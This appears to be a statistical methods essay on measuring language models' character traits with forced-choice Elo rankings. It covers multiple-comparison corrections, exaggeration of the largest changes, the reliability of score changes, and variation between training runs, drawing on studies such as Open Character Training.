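If only the choice noise remains, a change in a trait's score has the same error as the gap between two traits, 26 Elo points. A developer who decided in advance to look at *gentle* therefore needs a change of 52 points to tell it from noise. But a developer who looks through all 144 traits will find about seven changes of that size by chance, since 5% of 144 is 7.2.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The threshold for each trait is then 0.035%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.58 and the required change to 94 points. If no trait has really changed, the chance that any trait passes is at most 5%.

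That is stricter than necessary for a developer who wants a list of probable changes and can accept a few errors. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder rule in 1995. The tester sorts the 144 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i / 144, where i is its place in the order. The tester reports that change and all those before it. On average, at most 5% of the reported changes are false. The required change depends on how many traits moved, and is about 71 points if the list contains 20 traits and 61 points if it contains 60.

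The table shows how many comparisons each checkpoint needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. It assumes that choices are split almost evenly and that choice noise is the only source of error.

| Real change, in Elo points | One trait chosen in advance | One of 144 traits, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55,000 | 136,000 |
| 100 | 14,000 | 34,000 |
| 200 | 3,400 | 8,500 |

### Why the largest changes are exaggerated

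For each persona, Maiya and colleagues chart the five traits that rose most and the five that fell most. Selecting the largest changes also selects the largest errors. If training had no effect, the largest rise among 144 traits would average about 70 points, and the five largest would average 57. There would be a 97% chance that at least one trait rose by more than 52 points, the threshold for a single trait.

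The exaggeration shrinks as the real changes grow. The table assumes normally distributed true changes and an error of 26 points.

| Standard deviation of true changes | Five largest measured rises, average | True average for the same five traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 |
| 25 | 79 | 37 |
| 50 | 122 | 96 |
| 150 | 329 | 319 |

Training a model on a whole persona probably belongs in the last row, so the charts in *Open Character Training* are unlikely to be very misleading. The same kind of chart for two checkpoints from late in one training run could be mostly noise.

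One remedy is to select the five traits using half the comparisons and measure their changes using the other half. The measured changes are then right on average, although their error rises to 37 points. Another remedy is to plot all 144 changes with their intervals.

A related mistake is to pick the traits that ranked highest before training and look at how their scores changed afterwards. High scores in the first run are partly luck, so they tend to fall in the second. If the reliability is 0.90, a trait that scored 300 points above average will fall by about 30 points even if nothing has changed.

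### The reliability of a change

Changes are less reliable than the scores they come from. Write R for the reliability of each ranking and r for the correlation between the two rankings, and suppose that both sets of scores have the same variance V. The variance of the changes is 2 × V × (1 − r), and the part due to error is 2 × V × (1 − R). The reliability of the changes is therefore

1 − (1 − R) / (1 − r) = (R − r) / (1 − r).

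If two rankings each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.85, the changes between them have a reliability of (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.33. Two thirds of the variance in the changes is noise, even though each ranking looks reliable on its own.

| Reliability of each ranking | r = 0.44 | r = 0.70 | r = 0.85 | r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
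| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

When r equals R, the two checkpoints agree as well as two runs of one checkpoint would, and the reliability of the changes is 0.

The formula needs an adjustment when training widens the spread of the scores. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 50 points before training and 150 after, and the two rankings correlate at 0.30. The changes then have a reliability of about 0.96.

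Low overall reliability doesn't rule out a large change in one trait. If *sycophantic* falls by 200 points and no other trait really changes, the overall reliability of the changes is only about 0.29, because the other 143 measured changes are noise. But the fall in *sycophantic* is more than seven times its standard error.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) ran the test with the same 144 traits on nine recent models, using 10,256 comparisons per model. It also compared GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o. The two rankings correlated at 0.831, but some traits changed rank substantially. *Poetic* fell from 29th to 124th, *patient* rose from 79th to 17th, *structured* rose from 9th to 1st, and *mystical* fell from 111th to 136th.

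Krishna and colleagues don't compare these shifts with a repeated run of either model, but the expected noise can be calculated. Each trait appears about 142 times. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150 points, a change must exceed about 87 points to stand out from noise for a trait chosen in advance, or 158 points when all 144 traits are checked. Under the same assumption, the rank changes correspond to about 290 points for *poetic*, 200 for *patient*, 160 for *structured* and 125 for *mystical*. The first two changes are almost certainly real. *Structured* is borderline, and *mystical* would pass only if it had been chosen in advance.

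*Structured* rose eight places and *mystical* fell 25, but the score for *structured* changed more. Scores are closer together in the middle of the list, so a 50-point change moves a trait about 19 places there but only three or four near the top.

This crowding also affects Krishna and colleagues' conclusion that distinct personalities develop in the middle ranks. They calculated how much each trait's rank varied across the nine models, and the standard deviation averaged 9.2 places for the top traits, 22.5 for ranks 51 to 100, and 15.7 for the bottom traits. If every trait's score varied equally between models, by just enough to produce the mean correlation of 0.763 that they found, the standard deviation would be about 23 places for ranks 51 to 100 and about 17 for the ranks above and below. So the middle and bottom traits vary about as much as expected, and the only unusual result is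 how closely the models agree on the top traits, such as *systematic* and *methodical*.

The correlation of 0.831 probably also reflects a real difference. Two runs of one model would correlate at about 0.95 if its true scores were spread over 150 points, but at only about 0.75 if the spread were 50 points, in which case 0.831 would be no evidence of a difference. GPT-5.1 clearly has strong preferences, since its creative traits average 757 points, far below the centre of 1000. Its ranking also correlates more strongly with Claude Haiku 4.5's, at 0.906, than with GPT-4o's.

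### Did three models converge?

Noise could also explain part of the rise from 0.44 to 0.87 in the average correlation between Maiya and colleagues' three models. Correction for attenuation divides a measured correlation by √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two rankings. It works because independent errors leave the covariance between the rankings unchanged on average but increase each ranking's standard deviation, which lowers the measured correlation.

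After training, preferences are strong. With a reliability of 0.98, the corrected correlation is 0.87 / 0.98 = 0.89. The untrained models would have been equally alike if their rankings had a reliability of 0.44 / 0.89 = 0.49. Whether it was that low depends on how widely their scores spread and how Maiya and colleagues calculated Elo. The table gives the corrected value of the 0.44 correlation, where K is the step size of the running Elo updates.

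| Standard deviation of the untrained models' measured scores | Bradley-Terry fit | Running Elo, K = 16 | Running Elo, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 150 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Noise explains nearly all of the rise in only one of these nine cases, and little of it in most of the others. The text of *Open Character Training* gives neither the standard deviation nor the update rule. It reports that the most common score is about 1000, but this doesn't show whether the scores come from running updates or a full Bradley-Terry fit. Both can have that centre, since LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes multiplying Bradley-Terry scores by 400 and adding 1000 as "purely cosmetic".

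The existing data allow another check besides a Bradley-Terry refit. Maiya and colleagues ranked each untrained model's traits under both "adopt" and "feels most like you", and noise and any difference in meaning can only lower the correlation between the two rankings. If they correlate at 0.80, for example, the reliability can't be as low as 0.49. Averaging running Elo scores over many orderings of the comparisons would also help. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that Elo ratings of language models become stable with 100 or more orderings, and that a small K works better when the competitors are closely matched, as an untrained model's traits probably are.

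Even if the rise in correlation is real, the models' scores may have moved further apart. A correlation measures the differences between models relative to the spread across traits, and training increased that spread. Suppose the true spread grew from 50 to 150 points. With corrected correlations of 0.50 and 0.89, the typical difference between two models' scores for the same trait would have risen from 50 to about 70 points. The models would agree much more about the order of the traits but differ more in how strongly they prefer each one. This could happen if training makes the same large changes to every model's scores and leaves their original differences in place. To check this, Maiya and colleagues would need to report the standard deviation of the score differences between models as well as the correlation.

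### Agreement over ten categories

The number of ranked items also limits what a correlation between models can show. Wang and colleagues had 20 models each make 900 choices, at temperature 1, between questions from ten categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The median Spearman correlation between two models' category rankings was 0.79, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models have similar preferences.

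A tester can get a 95% interval for one such correlation, r, by converting it to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), going 1.96 standard errors either side, and converting the ends back. The standard error of z is about 1.06 / √(n − 3) for n ranked items. For a correlation of 0.79 over ten categories, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95. Over 144 traits, it would run from 0.71 to 0.85.

The interval is wide mainly because there are only ten categories. Noise in the ratings contributes less, since each category appears in 180 comparisons and the top and bottom ones are typically more than 600 Elo points apart. The value of 0.79 is therefore fairly precise for these ten categories, but a different ten could give a very different value, which matters if the claim is about preferences over questions in general. Having 190 pairs of models doesn't solve this, since they all share the same categories.

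One category also has a large influence on the correlation between models. Nearly every model ranked "leisure" first, a category of questions that Wang and colleagues created from what models write when they can write anything. If two models both rank leisure first and their rankings correlate at 0.79, removing leisure lowers the correlation to 0.71 across the nine categories of real questions.

Agreement was lower for individual questions, with a median of 0.63. Each question appears in only nine comparisons, so its score has an error of at least 116 Elo points. A reliability of 0.80 would reduce a true correlation of 0.79 to 0.63. The design also never compares questions from different sets of ten, so the data can't show which set a model prefers, and the 0.63 mostly reflects the order within sets.

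Wang and colleagues repeated the test with professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy and found a median correlation of 0.53 between models, which they describe as weaker agreement than for questions. For a single pair of models, however, the interval around 0.53 runs from about −0.25 to 0.89 and overlaps almost entirely with the interval for questions. Position bias was also stronger for these tasks. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1. A model with this much bias almost always picks the first of two tasks that it would otherwise choose about equally often, so a sector's 160 comparisons give about as much information as two or three unbiased ones. Some of the near-zero correlations between models may therefore come from noise, and correcting each pair for its own reliability would show how many.

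### Scores are relative within a model

Forced-choice scores measure a trait only relative to the same model's other traits, and the fit fixes the average score, usually at 1000. If *supportive* scores 1250 in one model and 1200 in another, the first model isn't necessarily more supportive, because its other traits may be weaker.

The same problem affects changes in scores. Suppose training makes a model 300 points more inclined towards five traits and doesn't affect the other 139. Since the average stays at 1000, the five scores rise by about 290 points and the others fall by about 10. If training instead strengthens half of the traits by 200 points, their scores rise by 100 and the other half fall by 100, even though the model hasn't become less inclined towards any trait.

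Maiya and colleagues report that character training suppresses traits opposed to the persona, and take this as a sign that the model learned the spirit of its constitution. The average score is fixed, so a rise in some traits lowers all unchanged traits equally. That can't explain why opposing traits fall further than neutral ones. But the scores alone don't show that a *loving* model is less arrogant than before. Showing that would require human raters to judge how arrogant its ordinary replies are, without a choice between traits.

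ValueArena makes model rankings comparable across runs by including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every run and shifting all scores so that these three average 1500. This works as long as the three models stay the same. A trait test could similarly include a neutral option, such as "your usual manner", and measure every trait relative to it, although training can also change the model's usual manner.

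### One training run or several

Everything so far applies to two particular checkpoints. To support a claim about a training method, such as "this constitution makes models gentler", researchers also have to account for differences between training runs. They can't estimate the size of those differences from one trained model, however many comparisons they run on it.

Suppose *gentle* varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 40 Elo points. With one trained model and 25,000 comparisons each for it and the untrained model, the error in the estimated effect is √(40² + 18.6² + 18.6²) = 48 points, so the effect has to exceed 94 points. Five times as many comparisons on the same trained model lower this only to 88. Spreading the original 25,000 over five training runs, 5,000 for each, lowers it to 62. (These thresholds treat the 40 points as known. If the tester estimates it for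 one trait from five runs, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.8, but pooling the estimate over many traits mostly avoids this.)

How much training runs vary seems to depend on what researchers measure. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) fine-tuned ten models three times each. For each run, it correlated how linearly the model had represented various kinds of facts with how well its new knowledge of them generalised. The three correlations were 0.92, 0.92 and 0.93 for MiniCPM5-2B, but 0.85, 0.85 and 0.78 for Granite-4.2-3B and 0.85, 0.86 and 0.92 for Nanbeige4-3B. A researcher comparing Granite with Nanbeige would have found no difference from the first run of each, but a gap of 0.14 from the third.

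*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft, comes closer to character training. It trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on 134 personality traits, then repeated the training for 40 of them with the same data but a different random start. The similarities between traits, measured from the changes in the model's weights, correlated at 0.997 across the two starts. This is encouraging, but two models with similar weight changes could still differ in how often they pick *gentle*. The result also doesn't show how a new sample of training data would affect the similarities.

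Retraining also doesn't separate the effect of the constitution from the effect of training in general. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) studied spillover, meaning changes in traits other than the one a model was trained on. It tried to control for drift, the change caused by training on "nothing-in-particular". Drift alone had a correlation of 0.58 with the spillover from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies. A developer who finds that a model became more *formal* after training on a *loving* constitution should therefore compare it with a model trained for equally long on neutral data, not just with the untrained model.

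The correlation of 0.58 could be partly due to noise. If both changes were calculated from the same measurement of the untrained model, they share its error, and noise alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The measurements may be precise enough that this doesn't matter, and measuring the untrained model separately for each change would remove the problem.

A shared baseline can also mislead when a developer compares many trained models with one untrained model. *Character training side effects* trained Qwen 2.5 7B on eleven constitutions and scored each trained model on all eleven, relative to the untrained model. If the untrained model's score on one constitution is too low by chance, all eleven trained models appear to have improved on it. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is best to give the untrained model √11, or about 3.3, times as many as each trained one. The resulting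 table has 121 cells, so about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if training had no effect. Its bootstrap error bars don't include the variation that would come from training the models again.
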